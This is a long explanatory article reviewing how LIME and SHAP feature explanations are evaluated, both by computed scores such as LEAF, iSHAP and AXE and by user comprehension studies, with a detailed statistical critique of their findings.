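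*To trust or not to trust an explanation*, published in PeerJ Computer Science in 2021, introduces LEAF (Local Explanation evAluation Framework), a Python library that measures the accuracy of short explanations. It scores LIME and SHAP explanations of single predictions. The user sets $K$, the largest number of features the explanation may contain, and LEAF computes four measures for an explanation of that length.

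### The cost of dropping features

*Local concordance* compares the shortened explanation with the prediction itself:

$$\text{local concordance}=\max\bigl(0,\;1-|f(x)-g_K(x)|\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output and $g_K(x)$ is the output implied by the $K$ remaining features. The value is 1 when the two outputs match exactly, as they do with a complete SHAP explanation.

In the main example, a random forest uses ten features, including personality traits, to predict whether a person often consumes caffeine. For one person, the model's output is 0.72. The four largest SHAP values bring the total to only 0.67, and the local concordance is 0.949. LIME with four features has a local concordance of 0.78.

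A value of 0.949 is less impressive than it sounds because even an explanation with no features can score high. If the model's average output were 0.60, such an explanation would score 0.88 for this person. An explanation can also score high while reversing the model's prediction, as ELI5's shortened table for the 19-year-old Titanic passenger does with a local concordance of about 0.91.

SHAP's waterfall plot avoids the mismatch by combining the least important features into one row, so the bars still add up. In the caffeine example, that row would be +0.05. A reader can't tell whether it stands for six tiny contributions or for +0.30 and −0.25, which nearly cancel out. Adding up the hidden contributions without their signs would distinguish the two cases.

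The sum of ten independent, uniform features, which a tree of depth three approximates so badly, shows how accuracy improves with length. Suppose that the explanation of each case keeps the $K$ features furthest from their averages. The share of the variance in the predictions that it misses is

$$\frac{(10-K)(11-K)(12-K)}{10\times 11\times 12}$$

One feature recovers 25 per cent of the variance, two recover 45 per cent, four recover 75 per cent and eight recover 98 per cent. A four-feature explanation therefore leaves out a quarter of the variance, even though this model has no interactions and every SHAP value is exact.

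### Nearby cases, repeated runs and changed decisions

LEAF's *local fidelity* is similar to ELI5's check of its text explanations. Local fidelity uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to compare the labels that the model and the explanation give to altered copies of the case. LEAF makes these copies the way LIME does. Because LIME fits its explanation to such copies, the measure favours LIME, as *To trust or not to trust an explanation* acknowledges.

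SHAP is also at a disadvantage here because its values don't show how the prediction changes when a feature changes slightly. To get a linear model from a SHAP explanation, LEAF divides each SHAP value by the distance between the feature and its background value. If the background age is 40 and a 41-year-old gets +0.05 for age, the slope is 0.05 per year, which implies +0.55 for a 51-year-old. A SHAP plot doesn't imply this, so low local fidelity may partly reflect LEAF's conversion.

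*Reiteration similarity* measures whether repeated runs pick the same features. For each pair of runs, LEAF divides the number of features that appear in both explanations by the number that appear in at least one, then averages the results. If two four-feature explanations share three features, their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The measure ignores the features' order and weights.

The fourth measure, *prescriptivity*, tests whether the explanation works as a recipe for changing the decision. LEAF finds the smallest change to the case that, according to the explanation, would bring the output to 0.5, the boundary between the two classes. It then runs the model on the changed case $x'$:

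$$\text{prescriptivity}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|f(x')-0.5|}{0.5}\right)$$

In one example, a neural network gives a 49-year-old female smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. LEAF uses her SHAP explanation to change three features, including her systolic blood pressure, which drops from 235 to 125.5. The network's output falls to about 0.49, so the prescriptivity is about 0.98. This example was chosen because the explanation works well, and many other explanations do worse.

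### LIME and SHAP under a length limit

For the caffeine prediction, LIME and SHAP choose different sets of four features, and neither is better on every measure:

| Measure, with four features | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Local concordance | 0.78 | 0.949 |
| Local fidelity | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Same features in all 50 runs | No | Yes |
| Prescriptivity | Lower | Higher |

SHAP matches the prediction better and is a better guide to changing it, but it is much worse at reproducing the labels of nearby cases (local fidelity). Judging the explanations by local fidelity alone would have favoured the one that was less useful for changing the outcome.

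The experiments then cover 100 cases from the same dataset, six kinds of classifier and several explanation lengths. As expected, SHAP's local concordance rises with $K$ for every classifier. But local fidelity hardly improves, so a longer explanation doesn't necessarily describe nearby cases better. If the boundary between classes is strongly curved, a linear explanation will miss the curve however many features it includes.

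Prescriptivity depends more on the classifier than on length. It is high for linear and logistic models and moderate for random forests explained with SHAP, but poor for nearest neighbours, neural networks and support vector classifiers at every length tested. On this dataset, the linear and logistic models are right in only about 58 to 59 per cent of cases, compared with 90.4 per cent for the neural network and 92.5 per cent for the support vector classifier, so an analyst who wanted highly prescriptive explanations would have to give up much accuracy. On a breast cancer dataset, however, logistic regression ties for the highest accuracy at 98.6 per cent, so an analyst would lose no accuracy by choosing it.

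SHAP's perfect stability also depends on the number of features. With ten features, the software can evaluate every group of them, but with more than eleven it evaluates only a sample, which can change from run to run. On the other three datasets, which have 15, 30 and 279 features, SHAP's explanations are unstable and its local concordance is limited. The paper concludes that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME. These results are for Kernel SHAP, and versions designed for particular kinds of models may behave differently.

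Longer explanations also have a built-in advantage on reiteration similarity. Any two sets of eight features chosen from ten must share at least six, so their similarity can't fall below 0.6, while two sets of four may share none. An improvement from $K=4$ to $K=8$ therefore may not mean the method has become more consistent.

### Why a plain sum falls short

Even an explanation that includes every feature can be inaccurate if the features interact. In the example with outputs of 10, 20, 14 and 30, SHAP gives A a share of 13 and B a share of 7. Added to the starting output of 10, these shares give the correct output of 30 for both features, but they imply 23 for A alone and 17 for B alone, instead of 20 and 14. No other pair of shares would fit all four outputs either.

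Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, examined how LIME, SHAP and a similar method, Break Down, behave when features interact, and ran a large benchmark to see how often such explanations may mislead. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, measured accuracy by treating each explanation as a surrogate model. They took two real records, explained both, and built a new record by choosing each feature's value at random from one or the other. They added up the contributions attached to the chosen values and compared the total with the model's output for the new record.

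Combining SHAP values from different records can imply the wrong score. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness score example, a patient with both fever and cough gets +1 for fever, and a patient with neither gets 0 for no cough. Together, these values imply a score of 1 for a new record with fever but no cough, but the model gives 5.

On the Credit dataset, SHAP's totals recovered the model's outputs with an $R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7. Xu and colleagues' own method, iSHAP, reached about 0.9. For linear models, which have no interactions, all the methods recovered the outputs almost perfectly.

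iSHAP puts features that interact into groups and gives each group one number. To choose the groups, it minimizes

$$\Bigl(f(x)-\sum_{S} v(S)\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{S}\frac{|S|\,(|S|-1)}{2}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction relative to the average, $v(S)$ is what group $S$ contributes alone, and $|S|$ is the number of features in the group. The second sum counts the pairs of features that share a group, so $\lambda$ is the penalty for each pair. In the example with A and B, the prediction is 20 above the starting value. Separate features contribute 10 and 4, which leaves an error of 6, or 36 when squared. Grouping A and B removes this error but adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so iSHAP groups them whenever $\lambda$ is below 36.

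The comparison favours iSHAP because it leaves out the cases that iSHAP doesn't cover. If a new record takes fever from one patient and cough from another, an explanation that groups fever and cough gives no separate number for either. Xu and colleagues resample until they get a record that the explanations cover. iSHAP's advantage over SHAP on the remaining cases may still be real, but an $R^2$ of 0.9 doesn't mean that a reader could predict the effect of every change.

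Their example of a Covid-19 patient shows why grouping might still help. A random forest trained on 1,540 hospital patients correctly predicted that a 55-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes would survive. SHAP gives hypertension a contribution of +7.1 percentage points, as if it protected him. iSHAP groups age, hypertension and diabetes, and attributes 10.2 points to the separate features and 18.6 to their interaction. Xu and colleagues interpret this to mean that both conditions harm a man of 55 less than they harm the average patient, who is much older. They didn't test whether doctors understand the grouped explanation better.

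A method called NSHAP lists every interaction separately and produces 2,516 coefficients for the same patient. It does no better than SHAP on the Credit data, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Models with known contributions

For most models, nobody knows the correct feature contributions. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) avoided this problem by using models that add up separate terms, each with one feature or a few. The value of each term is its true contribution. They generated 2,000 such models from random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, and trained others on real data.

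Their main measure is cosine distance, which is 0 if the explained contributions are in the same proportions as the true ones and 1 if the two sets are unrelated. The results on real data strongly favour SHAP:

| Data and model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, additive curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), additive curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
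| Reoffending (COMPAS), neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home credit (FICO), additive curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home credit (FICO), neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP's near-perfect results are less surprising given how Carmichael and Scheirer score them. If a term uses several features, they add up the SHAP values for those features before comparing the sum with the term. In the example with A and B, the joint contribution is 20 and the SHAP values are 13 and 7, so the match is perfect. Values of 100 and −80 would also match perfectly. The test checks the total for each group of interacting features but not how it is divided among them, and a SHAP plot shows readers only the individual values.

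Even with this allowance, every explainer got worse as the models had more features, more interactions, or interactions among more features. On the handwritten digits, SHAP's worst explanation exaggerated some contributions and gave others the wrong sign, so a reader would think that part of the image had counted against a digit when it had counted in favour. Carmichael and Scheirer attribute such failures to the assumptions that features are independent and that models are locally linear. However, the features in the random formulas were independent, so SHAP's errors there probably come from approximations in the computation.

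An explanation can have an accurate total but still be wrong about individual features' contributions. If two features truly contribute +0.3 and −0.1, an explanation that swaps these values has the right sum and perfect local concordance. Across the seven combinations in the table, the correlation between how accurately explainers predicted the output and how faithfully they divided it among the features ranged from 0.20 to 1.00.

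Carmichael and Scheirer let the explainers use as many features as possible because they wanted faithful explanations rather than readable ones. Their results therefore don't include any accuracy lost by shortening an explanation, which replaces each correct contribution it cuts with zero.

### Why explainers disagree

An analyst who runs LIME and SHAP on the same prediction may get two short lists of features with little in common. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed said they had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86 per cent of responses to the paper's online study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

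Sometimes both explanations are right because they answer different questions. Suppose an applicant with no missed payments earns 60,000 pounds, twice the bank's 30,000-pound threshold for approval. If LIME tests only incomes within a few thousand pounds of hers, the decision never changes, so income gets a weight of zero. SHAP compares her with other applicants, some of whom earn too little, so income gets a positive value. Her income explains why she did better than the applicants who earn too little, but a small pay cut wouldn't change the decision.

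*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they use the same baseline, way of altering cases and definition of a feature's value. It recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output with the same features. One method may explain the probability of approval and the other the log-odds, or one may treat country of birth as a single feature and the other as forty columns.

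Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, point to another cause. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial records, some unlike any real case. Two models whose outputs match for every real applicant could behave differently on these records and so get different explanations.

### Scoring explanations with AXE

Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), which uses only real records. For each case, AXE finds the $k$ records most similar to it on the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest, then uses the model's predictions for those records to guess the model's prediction for the case. The score for a dataset is the share of correct guesses. If an explanation ranks the right features highest, records that are alike on those features should get the same prediction.

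One demonstration of AXE uses a neural network that predicts diabetes. For one person with a positive prediction, SHAP gives body mass index a negative contribution, while another method, Integrated Gradients, gives it a positive one. Using four features and five neighbours, AXE scores SHAP at 1.0, Integrated Gradients at 0.8, LIME at 0.6 and a simple gradient explanation at 0.4. Each score is presumably the share of the five neighbours with the same prediction, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one neighbour.

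AXE also can't show which method is right about body mass index, because it ignores the signs of the contributions. Two explanations that name the same four features with opposite signs get the same score. AXE can also give a high score to a feature that the model doesn't use. For example, if people in the same postcode tend to have similar incomes and payment records, postcode will predict a bank's decisions quite well even though the bank's model doesn't use it.

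The strongest result concerns explanations that hide discrimination. Rawal and colleagues used models that base decisions only on a protected feature, such as sex or race, but are built so that LIME or SHAP identifies a harmless feature instead. In all ten tests on credit and criminal justice data, AXE gave a higher score to explanations that named the protected feature. An older score that measures how much the output changes when important features change failed in three of the tests, and a similar score for unimportant features failed in seven. In one credit test, AXE gave the correct explanation 1.000 and the misleading one 0.680, while one of the older scores rated the misleading explanation higher, at 0.148 compared with 0.032.

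This is good evidence that AXE can detect a deception that the older scores miss. But the models and explanations in the test each use a single feature, which almost guarantees that people who match on the protected feature get the same decision. A model that gives sex a modest weight among twenty other features would be a harder test. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) applies AXE to another difficult case, explanations of different models that perform about equally well.

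AXE is at least suited to short explanations, since the user chooses how many features to count. It is motivated by user studies in which explanations were useful if they helped people predict what a model would do. AXE replaces those people with a search for similar records. The search can compare thousands of records on four features at once, which a person looking at four bars cannot do.

### When an approximate explanation is enough

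One reply to these findings is that an explanation needs to be accurate only for its purpose. The caffeine example supports this, because SHAP's four features were a better guide to changing the prediction than LIME's, despite a local fidelity of only 0.375. Someone who wants a different decision doesn't need an accurate description of every similar case.

The reply is weaker for other tasks. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a loan model uses sex, and sex ranks fifth. A four-row explanation leaves it out, even if its local concordance is 0.95. The auditor needs a longer list or a direct test of that feature, while an applicant may be better off with two features she can change. An analyst therefore can't choose the length from local concordance alone, because the right length depends on what the reader has to decide.

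A good score has limits even when the explanation is used to change a decision. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* warns that the heart patient's new values change only the model's prediction and don't mean that she would recover. The changed case may also be unlike any real patient, and the paper suggests considering only features that a person can control.

LEAF also follows the explanation more precisely than a reader could. It calculates a slope for each feature and works out how far to change the feature's value. An applicant who sees a bar of −0.2 beside her income knows her income counted against her, but she can't tell from the bar how much more she would have to earn.

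## A comprehension test of SHAP and LIME

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) showed people SHAP and LIME explanations, asked them questions and used their answers to calculate a comprehensibility score. LEAF and AXE, by contrast, evaluate short explanations without human readers.

### The participants and their task

Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds and experience in machine learning or data science took part for 20 euros each. The researchers excluded one who said he had been unable to concentrate. They randomly assigned 24 of the other 46 to see only LIME explanations and 22 to see only SHAP explanations. Only 12 had used tools of this kind before.

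The model was a small neural network that classified Boston homes as low, medium or high in price with 93 per cent accuracy. It used five features, including the number of rooms and the local crime rate. In a trial run, people relied on what the feature names meant to them instead of reading the explanations, so Jalali and colleagues renamed the features F1 to F5.

Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, ran into the same problem when they interviewed 39 people about a model that separates edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Some mushroom experts talked about the biology of fungi instead of interpreting the charts. Renaming the features, for example from "crime" to "F4", prevents this, but it also stops readers from using their knowledge, as they would in practice, to notice when a model treats a feature in a strange way.

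Each participant studied explanations of three homes that the model had classified as low-price. They then saw two more low-price homes, C1 and C2, without explanations, and answered four multiple-choice questions about each. The questions were about which two features strongly influenced the low-price class, how F2 influenced the decision together with F1 and F5, and how the values of F1 and F3 each affected the probability of a low price.

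### From answers to a score

A correct answer scored 2 points, a wrong one scored −1, and "I do not know" scored 0. The comprehensibility score is the total for both homes.

Under these rules, the score depends partly on how willing people are to guess. Someone with a probability $p$ of being right gains $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ points on average by answering, so guessing raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above one third. A person who is 50 per cent sure of each of four answers can expect 2 points from giving them, while an equally knowledgeable but more cautious person who says "I do not know" all four times gets 0.

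Jalali and colleagues also don't state a maximum score, so it is hard to say whether 13 points is a good result. Four questions at 2 points each should give at most 8 points per home, but the SHAP group averaged 8.18 on C1. Perhaps the question requiring two features was worth 2 points per feature, which would make the maximum 10 per home and 20 overall.

The questions also overlap. Jalali and colleagues expected the answers about F1 in the second and third questions to match, and used this to check for random answers. A person who misunderstood F1 could therefore lose points twice for one mistake.

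### No significant difference is not equality

The SHAP group averaged 13.73 points and the LIME group 11.42. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation in people's scores, gave $t=-1.56$ and $p=0.12$. If the two methods were equally comprehensible, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 12 per cent of studies of this size. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if this figure is below 5 per cent. Jalali and colleagues conclude that participants found LIME and SHAP equally comprehensible.

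That conclusion doesn't follow, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles and estimated that 76 to 85 per cent of those discussing a non-significant finding made the same mistake of treating it as a sign that there was no effect.

The published figures are enough to work out how large the difference could be. Dividing the gap by $t$ gives its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one study of this size to another:

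$$\frac{13.73-11.42}{1.56}\approx 1.48$$

The 95 per cent confidence interval is then about $2.31\pm 2.02\times 1.48$, or from −0.7 to 5.3 points. The data are compatible with a slight advantage for LIME, no difference, or a 5-point advantage for SHAP, which would be large given that changing a wrong answer to a right one adds only 3 points.

To support a claim of equality, researchers can use an *equivalence test*. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) and *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describe the usual procedure. Researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether they can rule out a difference that large in either direction. They can rule it out at the usual 5 per cent level if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the chosen limits.

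In this study, that interval runs from about −0.2 to 4.8 points. If a difference of 2 points matters, the test fails, because the observed gap is larger than that. It would succeed only if we considered a difference of 4.8 points negligible.

The study was far too small to reliably rule out a difference of half a standard deviation, which is about 2.5 points here. According to Lakens, a study needs about 70 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of doing so when there is no true difference. If SHAP really had an advantage of that size, a study with groups of 24 and 22 people would find a significant difference only about four times in ten. The result therefore leaves open whether SHAP is easier to understand than LIME.

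### Clear and borderline predictions

The model was more confident about C1 than about C2, which was closer to the boundary between price classes. The separate scores show a difference that the total partly hides:

| Home | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| C1 (more confident prediction) | 5.42 | 8.18 |
| C2 (less confident prediction) | 6.00 | 5.55 |
| Total | 11.42 | 13.73 |

The SHAP group did significantly better than the LIME group on C1, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the methods are equally comprehensible. SHAP scores fell significantly from C1 to C2, while LIME scores hardly changed. Jalali and colleagues conclude that SHAP explanations are less comprehensible near the boundary. But participants used the same three explanations for both homes, so the drop suggests that people found those explanations harder to apply to C2. With only one home at each level of confidence,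 the reason could be something about C2 other than its closeness to the boundary.

Jalali and colleagues say that "I do not know" answers about F3 can explain LIME's low score on C1. But the question was worth only 2 points, so those answers can account for at most 2 of the 2.76 points between the LIME and SHAP groups. Even that would require everyone in the LIME group to have given that answer and everyone in the SHAP group to have been right.

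"I do not know" may also have been a sensible answer. LIME's charts give ranges, such as F1 between 0.26 and 0.36. If C1's value for F3 was outside the ranges in the three examples, the LIME charts contained no direct information about it. A careful reader who answered "I do not know" would then score 0, while one who guessed correctly would score 2.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning. All nine could tell from a SHAP chart which features mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the prediction. But four also thought the chart showed what would happen if a feature's value increased, which it doesn't. A later test with 316 people measured both how well they understood an explanation and whether they recognized what it could not tell them. Participants recognized these limits significantly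 better when a chatbot pointed them out and offered a more suitable explanation.

### Predicting what the model will do

In the second part of their study, Jalali and colleagues showed participants an explanation of the model's prediction for one home from each price class, then asked what the model would predict for two new homes. The model had misclassified both, so participants had to predict its mistakes. The average predictability scores were 6.38 for LIME and 5.64 for SHAP, again with no significant difference.

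The score for the question about the model's prediction mixes the ability to identify that prediction with the ability to identify the home's true price class. Participants got 4 points for identifying both and 1 point for identifying only one, whichever it was. Anyone interested in whether people understand the model would want to separate participants who got only the prediction right from those who got only the true class right.

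Jalali and colleagues also counted how often people predicted the model's output correctly. Each person made two predictions, first with the original examples and then again after seeing additional ones:

| Group | Right | Wrong | "I do not know" | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, original examples | 20 | 23 | 5 | 42% |
| SHAP, original examples | 15 | 20 | 9 | 34% |
| LIME, additional examples | 31 | 15 | 2 | 65% |
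| SHAP, additional examples | 23 | 17 | 4 | 52% |

Random guessing among three classes would be right 33 per cent of the time, so people did little better than chance at first. The test was hard because both homes were misclassified, and people might do better on typical homes.

The additional examples were all close to the boundary between classes. Some were homes the model had misclassified, and others were counterfactuals, similar cases with a different outcome. Predictions improved in both groups, and the LIME group now scored significantly higher than the SHAP group. The number of people who identified both the true class and the model's prediction rose from 4 to 15 with LIME and from 7 to 12 with SHAP.

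Some of the improvement could have come from practice rather than from the new examples, because participants were answering the same questions about the same two homes for the second time. To separate the two effects, researchers could let half the participants try again without any new examples.

The evidence of improvement is also weaker for SHAP. In a direct comparison of the two rounds, SHAP's improvement was not significant ($p=0.055$). It became significant ($p=0.030$) only after Jalali and colleagues adjusted the scores to remove differences between people's overall levels. The second $p$-value is consistent with a test that treats 22 people's paired scores as if they came from 44 different people. The standard test of each person's change would give a $p$ of about 0.13 for SHAP, but LIME's improvement would remain significant. The same problem seems to affect the comparisons between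 C1 and C2, although SHAP's drop and its advantage on C1 remain significant after a rough correction.

No group worked without explanations, so the study can't show how much LIME or SHAP helped. Participants also saw bar charts of each example's feature values. One LIME user reported always comparing the new home with the labelled examples on these charts, and may have predicted the model's output without using LIME.

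### What people notice and formulas miss

Even with these problems, questioning people can reveal faults that a computed score would miss. Eight SHAP users said the plots confused them, partly because the scale changed from one plot to the next, so a feature with a small SHAP value could have a longer bar than one with a large value in another plot. The length of the bars would not affect a concentration score or LEAF's local concordance, because both use only the numbers.

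LIME's ranges could differ between homes in the same class, and some participants couldn't see why. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales, consistent explanations and more examples near the boundary. The advice about scales seems sound, but they didn't test any redesigned plots.

Someone can also read a chart correctly without understanding the model. One question in the second part asked what the model would predict from F1 alone, but this neural network needs all five features to make a prediction. The answer has to come from the explanation, so someone could answer correctly with little idea of how the network uses F1 with the other features. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) treats understanding the model and understanding the explanation as separate things to measure.

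The participants were all technically trained, so the results may not extend to other readers. A bank customer or a nurse might do worse with both methods. More experienced people scored higher in the SHAP group, but less experienced people scored higher in the LIME group, possibly because they took more time. The study also used only one small dataset.

### Later tests, and the missing test of ELI5

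No direct replication of the study seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is probably Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, which also used the Boston housing data. They gave quizzes to 546 people with at least a bachelor's degree, kept the meaningful feature names, and compared ways of plotting SHAP values instead of comparing SHAP with LIME.

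In the first of their two experiments, people understood bar charts and waterfall plots about equally well, but did worse with *force plots*, which line up the positive and negative contributions on either side of the prediction. This experiment had 267 participants, so its finding about bar charts and waterfall plots is much more precise than the one about LIME and SHAP. On the simplest questions, a typical participant using a bar chart was right about 87 per cent of the time. For the waterfall plot, the published regression implies a 90 per cent interval of roughly 84 to 92 per cent. Someone who considers a difference of 5 percentage points negligible could reasonably call the two equivalent on those questions.

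Participants in the quizzes also made a mistake that a better plot may not fix. When Collaris and colleagues asked how the predicted price would change if a feature increased, 91 per cent expected it to rise or fall according to the feature's importance. SHAP values alone don't show how a prediction would change. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people used common sense, for example by assuming that more crime must lower a home's price. They acknowledge that understanding the explanation is only a proxy for understanding the model.

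There also seems to be no published comprehension test of ELI5's output. The LIME results can't substitute for one, because Jalali and colleagues used the separate LIME package, whose charts look quite different from ELI5's coloured text and tables.

ELI5 can display the same explanation as plain text or as a web page. A researcher could therefore show two groups the same numbers in different formats and give a third group only the details of the 19-year-old Titanic passenger. The researcher could then ask all three groups what the model would predict for her and how that prediction would change if she had travelled first class.

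## Felt understanding, tested understanding and help with a task

How well people feel they understand an explanation can differ from how well they score when tested on it, and both can differ from how well they do a task such as spotting a model's mistakes. In experiments, SHAP explanations have done well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### What a refused applicant learns from a SHAP chart

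*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) compared felt and tested understanding in a randomized experiment with 400 adults in France. Participants imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros over 26 months. They read the other facts the algorithm used, such as having worked for five years and owning a car.

One group of 100 got no explanation. Another saw the complete rules of a transparent model, a logistic regression written as a points table, under which the application scored 201 points and needed more than 210. A third group saw a chart of Shapley values for a small neural network, with green bars for features that had helped the application and red bars for those that had hurt it. The last group read two counterfactual statements about the same network: it would have approved a loan of between 3,000 and 4,000 euros,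 or one lasting less than 12 months.

Participants first rated their agreement with statements such as "You understand the loan algorithm" from 1 to 7. They then answered two factual questions on each of three subjects: what had counted for or against them, how to improve the application, and what the algorithm would do if other details changed. These were the averages:

| Measure | No explanation | Transparent | Shapley | Counterfactual |
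|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Tested understanding (0 to 2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Felt ability to improve the application (1 to 7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Tested ability to improve it (0 to 2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Felt ability to predict other cases (1 to 7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Tested ability to predict them (0 to 2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

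People felt that they understood the transparent model better, but they scored higher on the test of understanding with the Shapley chart. John-Mathews reports significance tests only against the group with no explanation, not between these two groups. Assuming 100 people per group, the published averages and overall test statistics give an estimated $p$ of about 0.04 for the transparent model's lead in felt understanding and about 0.11 for the Shapley chart's lead in tested understanding. The first difference is therefore fairly convincing, but the second could be due to chance.

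The questions may also have favoured the chart. One was whether five years in work had counted for or against the applicant. A reader can tell this from the colour of a bar in the chart, but the points table lists it as 42 points, and the reader has to check the other rows to see that 42 is the most available for employment.

The table was more helpful for the other questions. The Shapley chart doesn't show whether a larger or smaller loan would do better, but the table lists the points for every amount. A loan of 3,500 euros gets 9 more points than one of 1,500. Most people would expect the opposite, which may be why the group without an explanation averaged only 0.49 out of 2 on improving the application. The Shapley group did hardly any better, at 0.55, although it felt significantly more able to improve the application.

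This is the clearest warning in the experiment, because a refused applicant could think she knows what to change and then reapply with a worse request. Most people in Collaris and colleagues' quizzes made a similar mistake about house prices.

John-Mathews concludes that practitioners should prefer transparent models where they can. The results support this for applicants who want to change the outcome, especially since the two models performed about equally well on the credit data. They support a general rule less strongly, because everyone saw the same hypothetical refusal and each tested score is based on only two questions. John-Mathews describes the results as preliminary.

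### A SHAP extension that felt clear

The French experiment compares group averages, so it can't show whether the most confident people were the ones who did badly. In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Pairwise Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Models on Tabular Data*, Wetzel (2025) looked for a link between individuals' ratings and their answers.

Wetzel explained a model that predicts life satisfaction from survey answers. One explanation, Embedded SHAP, plots many people as points and places those with similar SHAP values close together. The plot also shows how the points move as the model adds decision trees during training.

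Each Amazon Mechanical Turk worker saw two of six explanation methods. Wetzel accepted 94 of 129 submissions and rejected the others for problems such as irrelevant or apparently AI-generated answers. For each method, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered one multiple-choice question about how the method works. Two more questions required them to apply the explanation to the model.

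Embedded SHAP had the highest average rating for felt understanding, at 4.00. The thesis credits it with a significant improvement, but the evidence is only that people felt they understood it better than some other methods, such as a small surrogate tree. The 16 people who saw both Embedded SHAP and ordinary SHAP gave the two the same average rating, and 9 of them found ordinary SHAP more useful, while 6 preferred Embedded SHAP.

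People did better on the question about how the method works when it was about ordinary SHAP than when it was about Embedded SHAP. After adjusting for education and other differences, Wetzel's figures imply that the odds of a correct answer were about ten times as high for SHAP. A person with a 30 per cent chance of answering correctly about Embedded SHAP would have about an 82 per cent chance with SHAP. The estimated odds ratio is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2.5 to 43. Each method also had its own question, so the one about Embedded SHAP may have been harder.

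The result was the opposite for questions about applying the explanations. Participants did significantly better with Embedded SHAP than with any other method, including ordinary SHAP. But everyone who saw Embedded SHAP had also seen ordinary SHAP, and the questions again differed, so it would be rash to conclude that the extension either harms or improves understanding.

The results for individuals give more reason to doubt ratings. Across all methods, each extra point of felt understanding went with a score about 0.13 points lower on applying the explanation ($p=0.019$). Participants with a master's degree or higher rated their understanding 0.66 points higher than those with a bachelor's degree did, but their odds of answering correctly how a method works were only about a fifth as high.

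Wetzel suggests that highly educated people may overestimate how well they understand complicated things, and notes that they finished the survey faster. But careless participants could produce the same pattern by claiming an advanced degree, giving high ratings and clicking quickly through the questions. The attention checks will have removed some of these people, but perhaps not all.

The tests have faults too. One question shows two paths through a surrogate tree and asks what the difference between them means. The answer key lists as correct the statement that people are more likely to be depressed when their physical health is bad. That may be true, but the tree only shows how the model uses depression in its predictions, not how common depression is in each group. A careful reader who rejected the statement would lose half the marks. Wetzel acknowledges that the multiple-choice questions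 did not work as expected.

### Judging whether the model is right

Someone may understand an explanation perfectly and still do a task no better. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) tested this with a simplified version of fraud analysts' work. An alert is a case that a model has classified as positive, and the analyst has to decide whether the model is right.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates on a machine-learning course judged alerts from a model that predicted whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They always saw the person's five features and the model's confidence in its prediction. Each student also saw SHAP values for some judgements but not others (a *within-subject* design), so differences in ability between students could not explain the result.

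To measure effectiveness, the researchers showed the students ten alerts twice, first without SHAP values and then with them. The students were right 59 per cent of the time before seeing the values and 61 per cent afterwards. The researchers had decided to treat a difference of less than 5 percentage points as negligible, and an equivalence test ruled out a larger difference. This is much better evidence of no meaningful difference than the 46-participant comparison of SHAP and LIME.

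The published test statistics imply an improvement of about 1 point, with a 90 per cent interval from roughly −1 to 3. The true interval is probably wider, because the test treats all 978 pairs of judgements as independent, although each student made about ten of them. Even if the interval were 50 per cent wider, it would stay within the 5-point limit.

The result for mental effort is weaker. Students rated their effort on a nine-point scale at an average of 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it, which the researchers again found equivalent. But the students judged five alerts without SHAP and then five different ones with it, so the effect of the explanation can't be separated from the effects of practice or differences in difficulty between the alerts. The researchers also left out two of the five alerts with SHAP because students had found them significantly less demanding than the rest.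 If the SHAP values made those two easy, leaving them out hid a real benefit.

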